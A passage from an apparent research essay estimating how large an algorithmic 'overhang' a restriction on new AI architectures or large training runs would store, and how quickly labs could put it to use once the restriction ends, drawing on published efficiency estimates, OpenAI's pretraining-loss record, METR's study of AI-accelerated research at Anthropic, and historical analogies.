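Under Plan A, labs would also be using every permitted design, so the stored gain would come only from the banned ones, which every developer in the world could read how to build. Developers would probably also have many more chips, since the plan relies on growing compute for most of its progress. One participant in the discussion would rather restrict the chip supply heavily and let algorithms improve more slowly, and thinks that this alone could often gain 15 to 30 years. If that arrangement collapsed, there would be fewer banned designs to release and less hardware to run them on.

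## How large the stored gain could be

Suppose a restriction stops labs from using new algorithms while researchers keep finding them. If known efficiency rises by a factor g each year and the restriction lasts T years, then

stored gain = gᵀ

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. That makes g = 2^1.5, or about 2.83 a year. Three years of progress at that rate would store a gain of about 23 times.

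A rule against better architectures stores less, because labs can still use better data and training methods. The gains multiply, so it is easiest to measure architecture's share of them in logarithms. If that share is s, then

stored gain = gˢᵀ

If s is a quarter, withholding better architectures for three years stores a gain of the fourth root of 23, or about 2.2. The remaining factor of about 10 comes from improvements that the lab could use throughout.

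The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, helps show what these factors mean for capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that works out to 15 points for every tenfold increase in training compute. If better algorithms raise the score as much as the equivalent increase in compute would, a 2.2-fold stored gain is worth about 5 points and a 23-fold gain about 20. For comparison, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives scores, apparently on the same index, of 127 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 149 for o3, an early reasoning model.

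### Why estimates of the rate differ so much

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates of g from 3 to 60 a year. The best guess in Epoch AI's essay on the subject is 10, with an 80% chance that the true rate lies between 2 and 50. Small differences in g matter a great deal after three years:

| Yearly rate g | All progress withheld for 3 years | Only architecture withheld (s = ¼) |
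|---|---|---|
| 2.83 (Ho and colleagues) | 23 | 2.2 |
| 3 (low end of the cited range) | 27 | 2.3 |
| 10 (Epoch AI's best guess) | 1,000 | 5.6 |
| 60 (high end of the cited range) | 216,000 | 22 |

Part of the trouble is a lack of data. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and few benchmarks cover many years because models soon reach the top scores. A common method is to measure how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls. With so few models to compare, the results can be absurd. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Treating that as a month of ordinary progress would imply that the compute needed falls by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, each year.

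Ho and colleagues instead fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models. Their interval for the halving time runs from about 2 to 22 months, so three years of withheld progress could store a gain of anywhere from 3 to 260,000 times. They assumed that all labs had equally good algorithms at any given time, which is false. Parker Whitfill, one of Cunningham's co-authors, has argued that correcting for this could lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

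The estimates also differ in scope. Ho and colleagues looked only at pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, whereas Epoch AI's guess of 10-fold a year includes later stages of training and improvements in data. A few direct comparisons between old and new models give lower figures. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does much better on a standard knowledge test, which implies a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss (its error in predicting text) fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

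If g is high, s is probably low. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, it would have risen almost a millionfold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two designs are fairly similar. Epoch AI thinks better data explains much of the gain. If so, architecture accounts for well under a quarter of progress when g is 10, and the table's figures of 5.6 and 22 are too high.

### How much of the progress is architecture

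*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on s. Patel and Han took a public recipe for building a model and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on different combinations of the two using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the whole period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. On a logarithmic scale, the recipes contributed about a third of the gain.

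Architecture's share must be smaller than a third, because the recipes also include changes to the training method, such as better optimisers (the procedures that adjust a model's parameters). We can also use the result directly, without g and s. If six years of better recipes give a gain of a factor of 3.7, three years give the square root of that, about 1.9. This is close to the 2.2 above and doesn't depend on an estimate of the overall rate.

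The experiment may understate how much architecture matters at the frontier. Patel and Han suspect careful data selection helps small models more than large ones. They also think work on models has helped mainly by making larger amounts of compute usable. As models grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory or become very slow, and many architectural changes fix such problems. A lab that had to keep an old design might therefore be unable to put all its new chips into one training run. Ending the restriction would then also release a compute overhang, which the formula leaves out.

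Architecture looks much more important over a longer period. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of about 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023. They attribute a factor of 352 to the switch from LSTM to transformer, 3.7 to a better balance between model size and data, and 2.6 to everything else. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to the transformer makes up 72% of this gain, and 59% of the larger 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for the same years.

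With s at 59%, a three-year restriction would store a gain of about a factor of 6. Hardly any real restriction would store close to that amount, because the gains arrived unevenly. In most three-year periods, architecture improved by perhaps a factor of 2. A restriction that began just before the invention of the transformer would have stored far more, since the estimates that Gundlach and colleagues give or cite for that change range from about 20 to 77 at the budgets of the time. One such change in eleven years suggests very roughly a one-in-four chance that another would occur during a three-year restriction. This estimate is weak because it rests on a single event and because labs now have AI systems helping them search for better architectures.

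### Gains that grow with compute

The transformer's gain was so large because its advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. Gundlach and colleagues expect the factor of 352 at 2023 budgets, around 10²² FLOP. A lab under a strict training cap could have tested the transformer at 10¹⁵ FLOP and measured a sixfold improvement without realizing that it was storing a gain of several hundredfold at larger budgets.

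The figure of 352 is shaky because the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP. It comes from extending a line across five orders of magnitude of compute, so a small error in the slope would change it a lot. The experiments provide stronger evidence that the gain grows than they do for any estimate of its size.

Scale dependence also undermines an assumption in the economics of AI. In the basic model used by Cunningham and colleagues, capability depends only on effective compute, so doubling the efficiency of the algorithms has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. Researchers can then use scaling laws, which describe how models improve with compute, to calculate the value of better algorithms. If an algorithm helps large runs more than small ones, the two doublings are no longer equivalent, and scaling laws measure only the effect of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite rates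 of pretraining progress of 1.5x a year at small scale and 2.5x at the frontier, which compound to 3.4x and 16x over three years.

The gain from a withheld design should therefore be measured at the amount of compute its owner will have when the restriction ends. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) uses made-up numbers to show how much the amount of compute matters. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the new algorithms look 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company runs the new algorithms on the 2025 budget, the old ones might need only 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the result, a gain of 2.5 times. The relevant gain is 3.3 times if the restriction lets compute grow, but 2.5 times if it freezes compute.

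The stored gain also depends on which design the lab may keep using. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters. Measured against an LSTM, the advantage of such a model grows by about 63% a year as budgets rise. Measured against an ordinary transformer, it stays at about 2 forever. A lab restricted to ordinary transformers would store a factor of 2 in this design however long it waited, and the impressive growth against the LSTM would be irrelevant, since nobody proposes to send labs back to LSTMs. (Not everyone agrees that the factor is constant. In another of Davidson's made-up examples, it rises from 1.1 in small runs to 4 in large ones.)

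A stored gain that depends on scale is worth much less to anyone without a large cluster. For small models trained with around 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade or so of better algorithms may have provided only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain that better chips would provide in ten years.

Barnett is concerned that algorithmic progress will eventually let someone train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer graphics card. If the best designs show their advantage only in large runs, this will take longer than the headline rates of progress imply. It could still happen, because some improvements help at every scale and because even a small group can afford far more than 10¹⁶ FLOP.

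### Two reasons the stock may be smaller

The formula assumes that researchers find new designs as quickly under a restriction as without one. That may be nearly true under a use ban, since labs can still train at full size. It is probably not true under a training cap, because researchers can't recognise a scale-dependent design until they test it at large scale. Compute for notable models grew about fourfold a year in the period Gundlach and colleagues studied, and they suspect this growth drove much of what others had measured as a steady flow of new ideas.

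If progress under a tight cap roughly matches the small-scale rate of 1.5 times a year, and architecture accounts for a quarter of that progress, three years would store a gain of about 1.4 times. At the frontier rate of 2.5 times a year, the gain would be 2.0 times. Researchers could recover some of the difference later by looking for large-scale designs, but that part of the gain would not be ready to use as soon as the cap ended.

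How much a cap would slow discovery is disputed. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks algorithmic progress might be much slower if training runs could not grow. But METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that it could foresee no bottlenecks to progress at Anthropic, which Davidson counts as evidence against this view. Very small experiments also produce useful ideas. In one public competition, entrants try to train a small language model to a set loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. The Muon optimiser, which was contributed to this competition, is now used to train frontier-scale models such as Kimi K2, and AI agents have begun to submit improvements too. Even the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would allow eight H100s without monitoring.

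The other reason is that the benefits of withheld designs can overlap. For instance, two changes that each make training more stable may help little more together than either does alone. When Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate gains from the changes they tested, they got a factor of 21.7. When they trained a model with all the changes at once, the gain was a factor of 7.9, whose logarithm is about two-thirds that of 21.7. If the same ratio held for five shelved designs that each gave a gain of 1.5 times, using all five would give a gain of about 3.9 times, rather than the 7.6 times found by multiplying.

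This correction applies to a list of separately tested designs. It does not apply to gᵀ, because estimates of g come from finished models whose developers had already combined their improvements. Reducing the historical trend's figure of 23 for overlap would therefore count the overlap twice. The correction also does not apply between architecture and data, because Patel and Han found that those gains were mostly independent.

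### What OpenAI's pretraining record adds

Most of these rates describe the years before AI systems did much AI research. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) provides newer evidence. It reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on code that the company had kept out of training.

Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the 13 models for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines to the data, with a break in February 2026. The loss, measured as the logarithm of perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast.

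Putting this factor straight into the formula would be a mistake. Suppose that, over this short range, the loss falls in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. Making the slope 7.1 times as steep then raises the yearly growth factor to the power of 7.1. If effective compute had been tripling every year before the break, it would have grown by a factor of about 2,400 a year afterwards, which is very hard to believe. If it had been growing by a factor of only 1.3 a year, the new factor would be about 6.4, which is fast but not out of line with earlier estimates.

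The early rate was probably unusually low. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss despite coming almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in that period came mostly from later stages of training. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research and used chips it had been unable to exploit. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described the model released around the time of the break as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

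gw offers this as the explanation to beat and does not claim to have proved it. If it is right, the break in OpenAI's curve is the closest thing on record to the release of a stored gain, although technical trouble held the improvements back and no rule was involved. It would also mean that the sevenfold figure exaggerates the change in the underlying pace. Running the two slopes together over the four years from late 2022 gives an average fall of about 0.047 a year, and the 2026 slope is a little over three times that.

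The data have other weaknesses. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can shift the scores. It also measured the loss on a fairly small sample. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this. Two indices of capability also show no break where the loss does. In a note of 5 December, reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use extra output tokens.

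Doubling the old pace is probably a better update than multiplying it by seven. Davidson reads METR's report on Anthropic as evidence that AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of research there. Doubling progress on a logarithmic scale squares the stored gain. Three years of all algorithmic progress would then store a gain of about 500-fold instead of 23-fold, and three years of architecture progress about 4.8-fold instead of 2.2-fold. The 4.8 may be too high, because Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with improvements that take few resources to check, such as running models more efficiently, and less with architectures, which take more.

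Pachocki published the figures partly to propose loss as a basis for slowing down. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the idea as labs adopting common limits, based on loss and other measurements, that they would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the data but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. According to Lorica, Anthropic worries, among other things, that labs would rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and would use the wait to find better ways to train.

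The stored gain under such a limit could be much larger than under a rule against new architectures. A lab at the limit could adopt any design, but each pretraining improvement would only let it reach the same loss with less compute. In the formula, s would be 1, so three years at the 2024 rate would store a gain of 23 instead of 2.2, plus any leftover pretraining compute. Reinforcement learning would use some of that compute and reduce the benefit of the limit. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but are 22 points apart in capability.

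### Taking apart the 32,000-fold jump

Much larger numbers circulate in debates about pausing AI. In one forum discussion, held when Nvidia's RTX 4090 was still its newest gaming card, a commenter argued that a three-year pause on the largest training runs would end in a jump of about 32,000:

64 (better chips) × 64 (better algorithms) × 8 (more spending) = 32,768

The figure for chips is the weakest. The commenter assumed that Nvidia would release three new generations in three years, each four times as fast as the last. The fourfold speedup was based on the 4090 running AI models four times as fast as the 3090. Nvidia's gaming generations have come about two years apart. Belrose cites a longer-run rate at which computing power per dollar doubles every two and a half years, which would multiply it by 2.3 in three years.

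Spending is harder to judge, since a lab that can't do large runs may not set money aside for them. The commenter assumed that spending on a single run would double every year, which was slower than the historical trend. Training compute reflects both chips and spending, and Cunningham and colleagues cite growth by a factor of 4 to 5 a year since 2010. Over three years, that comes to a factor of 64 to 125, compared with the commenter's 512.

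Another participant objected that a pause would also reduce demand for chips. The commenter replied that gamers and people running existing models would keep demand up. That reply looks stronger now that AI companies use so many of their chips to serve paying customers.

The figure for algorithms is a factor of 4 a year, within the range of published estimates. Part of the argument for it was that hobbyists keep finding ways to run models faster on their own computers. Those speedups make existing models cheaper to use but don't reduce the cost of training new ones.

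| | Forum estimate | Historical trends | Only architecture withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and spending | 512 | 64 to 125 | 1 |
| Algorithms | 64 | 23 | 2.2 |
| Total after 3 years | about 32,000 | about 1,500 to 2,800 | 2.2 |

Even the middle column describes an extreme case, in which a pause holds back everything, chips and research continue as before, and labs catch up completely. Without a pause, effective compute would also have grown by a factor of about 1,500 to 2,800 in those three years. Labs would make that gain in one step after the pause, but they would be no further ahead than if there had been no pause.

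For a rule that covers only architecture, the calculation leaves out chips and spending. At the 2024 rate, with architecture supplying a quarter of progress, the rule would need to last about 40 years to store a 32,000-fold gain. Another advance as large as the transformer would shorten that time.

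## How quickly a stored gain could be put to use

A stored gain causes a jump in capability only if developers can use it quickly. If a lab needs a month to turn three years of withheld designs into a frontier model, testers and governments will have almost no time to react. If the lab needs three years, capability may rise only slightly faster after the restriction ends than it would have without a restriction.

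### Catch-up and resumption

The two extremes are the catch-up and resumption models in Stein-Perlman's AI Impacts essay on overhang. After a three-year restriction, a lab returns to where it would have been under the catch-up model, but stays three years behind permanently under the resumption model.

Suppose a rule bars new architectures from January 2027 to January 2030. The table measures architectural progress in years at the pre-2027 rate. The "half recovered" column is for a lab that makes up half of the missed progress during 2030.

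| January | No restriction | Catch-up | Half recovered | Resumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2030 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2031 | 4 | 4 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 2032 | 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 2 |

If architecture supplies a quarter of progress at the 2024 rate, it multiplies effective compute by about 1.3 each year. In 2030, a lab that catches up fully would gain a factor of 2.9 from architecture, and one that catches up halfway would gain 1.9. A lab that resumes without catching up would gain 1.3, the same as in an ordinary year.

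To judge how close each of the two models is to the truth, Stein-Perlman asks how much weaker than GPT-4 a language model of the same size would have been if trained in 2018. If it would have been nearly as good, progress comes mostly from compute, and a lab can catch up as soon as it is allowed to use more. If it would have been far worse, labs need what they learn in the intervening years.

Stein-Perlman doubts full catch-up for two reasons. First, developers learn by iterating, so a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP will go better if the lab did one of 10²⁷ FLOP a year earlier. Second, AI progress leads to more progress, because better models bring in revenue, investors, talented staff and user data, and help with research. A lab that stops for three years loses three years of these benefits. Frightening capabilities could slow progress by provoking opposition, but he expects the feedback to speed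 it up overall.

Both reasons are weaker when a rule withholds only architectures, because the lab keeps its customers and staff and still learns how to manage very large runs. But it lacks experience with the new design at full size. Withholding architectures should therefore fit the catch-up model more closely than a general pause would.

### From a known design to a frontier model

A lab that knows a better design still has a good deal of engineering to do. It must tune the design on larger and larger models, because settings that work on a small model often fail on a big one. During this tuning, the lab also finds out how good a scale-dependent design is, though Gundlach and colleagues point out that it may have to commit a lot of compute first.

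The history of the Muon optimiser, a training method rather than an architecture, shows what tuning involves. Keller Jordan introduced it in October 2024 for very small models. By February 2025, researchers at Moonshot AI, a Chinese lab, had found that it needed two changes to work well on larger models. They added weight decay, which stops parameters from growing too large, and rescaled the updates.

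Training then became unstable as they scaled up further. Some of the numbers inside the attention layers, where the model compares tokens with each other, grew out of control. Moonshot had to invent a way to limit them before it could train the trillion-parameter Kimi K2. Such a failure can ruin a run that costs many millions of dollars, so labs are cautious. In 2024 Meta built its largest Llama 3 model as an ordinary transformer, and said it had avoided mixture-of-experts to keep training stable.

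A new design also needs efficient code for existing chips. If it needs a third of the arithmetic but its code does that arithmetic at a third of the speed, it saves no time. FlashAttention, a fast way of computing attention, shows how long writing efficient code can take, even for one of the most heavily optimised operations in the field. Nvidia began shipping the H100 in 2022, but the version of FlashAttention available in 2023 reached only about 35% of the chip's top speed. A version released in July 2024 reached about 75%.

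A new architecture may also require changes to infrastructure. A frontier training run uses many thousands of chips, and software has to divide the model among them and recover when something breaks. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model. If an architecture moves information in an unfamiliar way, engineers may need to divide the work differently and write new software for serving the finished model to customers.

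Finally, the lab has to train the model. DeepSeek pretrained its V3 model in under two months, and other large runs have taken longer. Adding chips shortens a run only up to a point, because each update to the parameters starts from the result of the previous one. After pretraining, the lab still has to do reinforcement learning and testing.

As a rough illustration, suppose the code and infrastructure take three months, tests at increasing scale take six, and the final training run takes three. A lab starting from a published paper would need a year. Under a training cap, it could finish the code and infrastructure and the small tests in advance, say the first two months of testing, leaving seven months of work after the cap ended. Under a use ban, it could finish all the work before the ban ended.

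Designs that break with current methods could take far longer to put to use. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review written for governments, described fundamental conceptual breakthroughs as rare and hard to predict. It added that a breakthrough might not improve capabilities immediately, because its effect may appear only at large scale and because developers have to fit it to their hardware, infrastructure and conventions. It concluded that overcoming the limits of current AI could take many years if doing so required such a breakthrough.

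The chapter on capabilities by 2030 in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives more weight to how long researchers need to learn whether an algorithmic change improved a model. It leaves open whether slow large-scale experiments will limit how much AI can speed up research.

### How fast earlier innovations spread

The time from first publication to use by a rival lab varies enormously:

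| Innovation | First publication or release | Use by another lab | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts | Google researchers' paper, January 2017 | Meta's Llama 4, April 2025 | 8 years |
| Muon optimiser | Keller Jordan, October 2024 | Moonshot's Kimi K2, July 2025 | 9 months |
| Reasoning training | OpenAI's o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months |

Meta was late to adopt mixture-of-experts. The French company Mistral released a popular open model of this kind in December 2023, 16 months before Llama 4. But Meta's eight-year lag is not unique, since looped transformers took as long to get from their first paper to a frontier model. In both cases, most of the delay came before the leading labs were convinced that the idea was worth the effort, so these lags are weak evidence of how fast the labs could have moved.

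Reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to make a model write out long chains of thought, spread much faster because o1 had shown that it worked. DeepSeek had a preview ready ten weeks after o1's release. Google released an experimental reasoning model in December 2024, and Anthropic released a reasoning model in February 2025. By the time of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reasoning systems were mainstream.

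But four months is probably too short for a new architecture. Labs can add reasoning training to an existing base model, whereas a new architecture usually requires a new base model. DeepSeek and Google may also have been working on the method before OpenAI released o1. Six months to a year and a half seems a reasonable guess for an architecture already proven in a frontier model. A design that labs have tried only under a training cap would take longer.

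Reasoning training also shows that the first model to use an innovation may capture only part of the gain. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fits trends to four measures of capability. On three of them, separate straight lines for models with and without reasoning fit best. The reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other curves fit almost as well, so the exact speed-up is uncertain. If a withheld architecture followed the same pattern, capabilities would jump when the restriction ended, then improve unusually fast for a period as labs learned to use the new design properly.

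The rest of society adopts new AI more slowly than rival labs do. According to the 2026 safety report, programmers widely adopted AI coding assistants within one to four years, while hospitals often need another three to five years to adopt a diagnostic system that already matches human accuracy in research. These delays would soften the economic effects of a jump in capability, but they offer little protection against a dangerous model inside the lab that trained it.

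### Why bottlenecks might slow the catch-up

The forum discussion that produced the 32,000-fold estimate began with a post arguing that labs would not catch up quickly after a general pause. Progress in AI needs better chips, more chip factories, data centres, research and new people entering the field. A pause would reduce demand for all of these, so they would be scarcer when it ended than if there had been no pause. Many of the steps also have to happen in a fixed order. The writer concludes that labs might need nearly as long to work through the overhang as making the same progress would have taken without a pause.

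According to the post, an overhang would also have to be used up quickly to do harm. Suppose that without a pause, the last stretch before superintelligence would take two years, and that safety researchers do most of their useful work during it. A pause would shorten that period only if labs then made the same progress in much less than two years. The writer thinks they would have to do it within months, or a year at most, and doubts that they could.

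The writer concedes that a sharp rise after a pause would be much less surprising if the pause held back only one input while everything else continued at the old speed. One commenter replies that this exception would apply in practice, because the only pause governments are at all likely to agree on is a cap on the largest training runs. Under such a cap, the commenter argues, chips would keep improving and companies that earn money from existing models would keep paying for research, so about 90% of the overhang problem would remain.

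A rule against new architectures fits the exception even better than a training cap does. It restricts one input but not chips, data, revenue or hiring, so the point about falling demand hardly applies. The point about order still does, because however many chips and engineers a lab has, it can't safely start the final run before the tests at scale, and it can't start those tests before the code works. After the restriction ended, these bottlenecks would therefore delay the jump by months, and probably not by years.

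### The search for overhangs in other technologies

We can also estimate how quickly technologies catch up by looking at history. For *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, Jeffrey Heninger looked through several hundred graphs from two collections of data. The Performance Curve Database has 135 entries, most of which track a technology's cost and production over time. AI Impacts' study of discontinuous progress has 21 cases, each with a measure of how good a technology was.

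Heninger looked for graphs with a clear upward trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the trend. For each one, Heninger checked whether something outside the technology, such as a war or a regulation, had caused the pause, and whether better inputs had driven the recovery. Heninger also considered technologies that governments had banned and then fully allowed again.

The closest match was the land speed record. It rose steadily until 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work. Apart from a new record in 1947, there was no significant progress until 1963. Engineers had by then developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers couldn't easily get them until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record. Speeds then rose extremely fast for two years but did not quite reach the old trend before progress stopped again.

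Even here, the stored improvement went unused for about five years after it became available, though hardly anyone was trying. The most expensive record-breaking cars cost millions or tens of millions of dollars, far less than an AI lab's budget, and Heninger suspects somebody would have built a jet car sooner if the record had mattered more.

Fibre-optic cables fit the expected pattern better, but their progress paused for a technical reason. Moving from the third generation of cables to the fourth required three changes that worked only together, so the improvement came late and all at once. Particle accelerators had similar spurts as new designs replaced exhausted ones. Neither case involved a restriction. Prohibition in the United States was a restriction, but Heninger found no usable data on the cost of making alcohol before and after it. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before,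 which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

Heninger concludes that overhang is at least uncommon and that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate. One reason Heninger suggests is that a ban dispels hype. Investors leave quickly and may come back quickly, but talented people who have chosen other careers are harder to win back. Heninger also compares AI with nuclear power, whose costs fell in the 1960s before stricter regulation reversed the trend. Supporters of nuclear power hope that looser rules would make reactors about ten times cheaper to build, as they were in the 1960s. They don't expect the millionfold drop that the old trend would have produced by now.

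The survey's several hundred graphs are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because most of the technologies never had a pause imposed from outside and so could not have shown an overhang. Only a few cases test the idea. The land speed record partly supports it, and there is too little data on Prohibition to decide. The survey justifies some doubt about a fast catch-up, particularly after a long general pause that drives people out of the field. It offers little guidance about a short restriction on designs in a rich industry that otherwise keeps growing.

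A comment on the AI Impacts survey gives another reason to treat AI differently from other technologies. Progress in many technologies is limited by research on the technology itself, so nothing accumulates when that research stops, but AI progress may be limited by compute, which keeps getting cheaper during a pause. Heninger would reply that AI companies are a major market for advanced chips, so a pause would slow chip progress too. That reply fails if a rule restricts only architectures, because such a rule does not reduce demand for chips.

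### Do the naval treaties fit?

Readers of Heninger's survey proposed the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as another case. It limited the battleships and aircraft carriers of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. The limits lapsed at the end of 1936, after Japan had withdrawn. In one dataset, the American navy's total tonnage rose from 2.0 million in 1940 to 11.3 million in 1945. Another reader counted carriers, treating each small escort carrier as 0.3 of a full-sized one, and found that the total rose from 7.3 to 61.2.

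Heninger looked into the case with the help of a naval-history writer and was not persuaded. The dataset mixes warships with supply ships and active ships with reserves, and in places it seems to be wrong by a factor of about ten. Even taken at face value, it shows a possible overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers. The timing also suggests that the war caused the buildup. American construction grew most after 1940, several years after the limits lapsed, and any war with Japan would have led the United States to build a great many ships.

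The treaties are also a poor match for a restriction on designs because they mainly limited quantity, as a cap on compute would. Their limits on the size of individual ships and the calibre of their guns are more relevant. American designers learned to get better performance out of the permitted weight. Aircraft, which the treaties did not restrict, changed from biplanes to much faster monoplanes, so even a carrier built within the limits became far more powerful. AI labs under an architecture rule would likewise improve whatever the rule left unrestricted.

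The battleship USS *North Carolina* comes closest to a stored design. A second treaty, signed in 1936, limited new battleships to 14-inch guns unless Japan refused to accept the limit, so the American designers made sure the ship could take 16-inch guns instead. Japan refused in 1937, and the navy switched to the larger guns before construction began. The stored design went into use almost immediately, but the ship did not enter service until April 1941 because building it took years. The equivalent step for an AI lab is a training run, which takes a few months.

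### Can automated research shorten the steps?

All these lags come from a time when people did most of the engineering. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of how far that has changed. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method. Between August and October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews. They compared the company's recent progress with its progress from March 2024 to October 2025, using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

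Since October 2025, scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic may have understated its earlier scores, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed and that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

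Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. If that is right, part of a leading lab's advantage is knowledge that rivals could use soon after learning it.

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this leaves out the compute a lab uses for experiments. If AI lets researchers test more ideas, the lab has a strong incentive to buy more chips for testing them. Once Tadepalli includes those chips, AI's own share of the acceleration falls below half. The model he uses, which comes from Ryan Greenblatt, is

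software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

In this model, ten times as much labour makes software progress only about 3.5 times as fast if research compute stays the same. Doubling the compute as well raises that to about 4.8 times.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses METR's result to estimate how much faster researchers must have become. Capability depends on both training compute and better algorithms. Because growth in training compute has not sped up, algorithms must improve about two to three times as fast to double the pace of overall progress. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour must rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. Each new idea is also harder to find than the last, so Cotra arrives at about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times.

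The gap between tenfold labour and doubled progress matters for a stored design. AI can write code for a new architecture or diagnose an unstable run in much less time than people need, but it can't make a two-month training run finish in a week. In the illustrative year above, suppose that half of the twelve months is engineering and half is waiting for machines. Tenfold labour cuts the total to

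6/10 + 6 = 6.6 months

If only three of the twelve months are waiting, the total is 9/10 + 3 = 3.9 months.

Whether this makes the jump more abrupt depends on how fast labs would have progressed without a restriction. At the old pace, they would have introduced the withheld designs over 36 months, and using them all afterwards takes 12, a third as long. At double the pace, labs would have made the same progress in 18 months. If using the designs afterwards takes 6.6 months, a little more than a third of that, the jump is about as steep as before compared with ordinary progress, though everything happens sooner. If it takes 3.9 months, less than a quarter, the jump is steeper.

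AI may well help more with using a known design than with finding a new one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* contrasts Claude's work on well-specified experiments with its judgement in choosing goals, where large gaps remain. Cunningham and colleagues similarly think AI agents could be effective at concrete algorithmic improvements but remain weaker at major breakthroughs. Getting a withheld architecture to run efficiently on a given chip is a concrete problem with a measurable result, so if this pattern holds, automated research makes catch-up more likely.

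People still do some of the most important work. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR found AI can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. Lorica (2026) cautions in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. There is no clear answer to whether an unfamiliar architecture deserves the company's largest training run.

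As AI takes over more of the engineering, waiting for computers to finish tests and training runs will make up a growing share of the time needed to use a stored design. A lab can shorten that wait by running more tests at once and using more chips for the final training run. Labs that keep buying chips during a restriction will therefore be able to use the withheld designs sooner.

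## How restrictions end and who gets the gain

A withheld architecture has no effect until somebody trains a model with it. Stein-Perlman notes in an essay for AI Impacts that if a limit on training is stable and nobody can evade it, it doesn't matter what labs would do without it. The same is true of a rule against an architecture. The withheld gain does harm only when the restriction fails or ends, and how that happens determines who gets the gain first and how much warning everyone else has.

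### Four endings

| Ending | Who gains first | How fast | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
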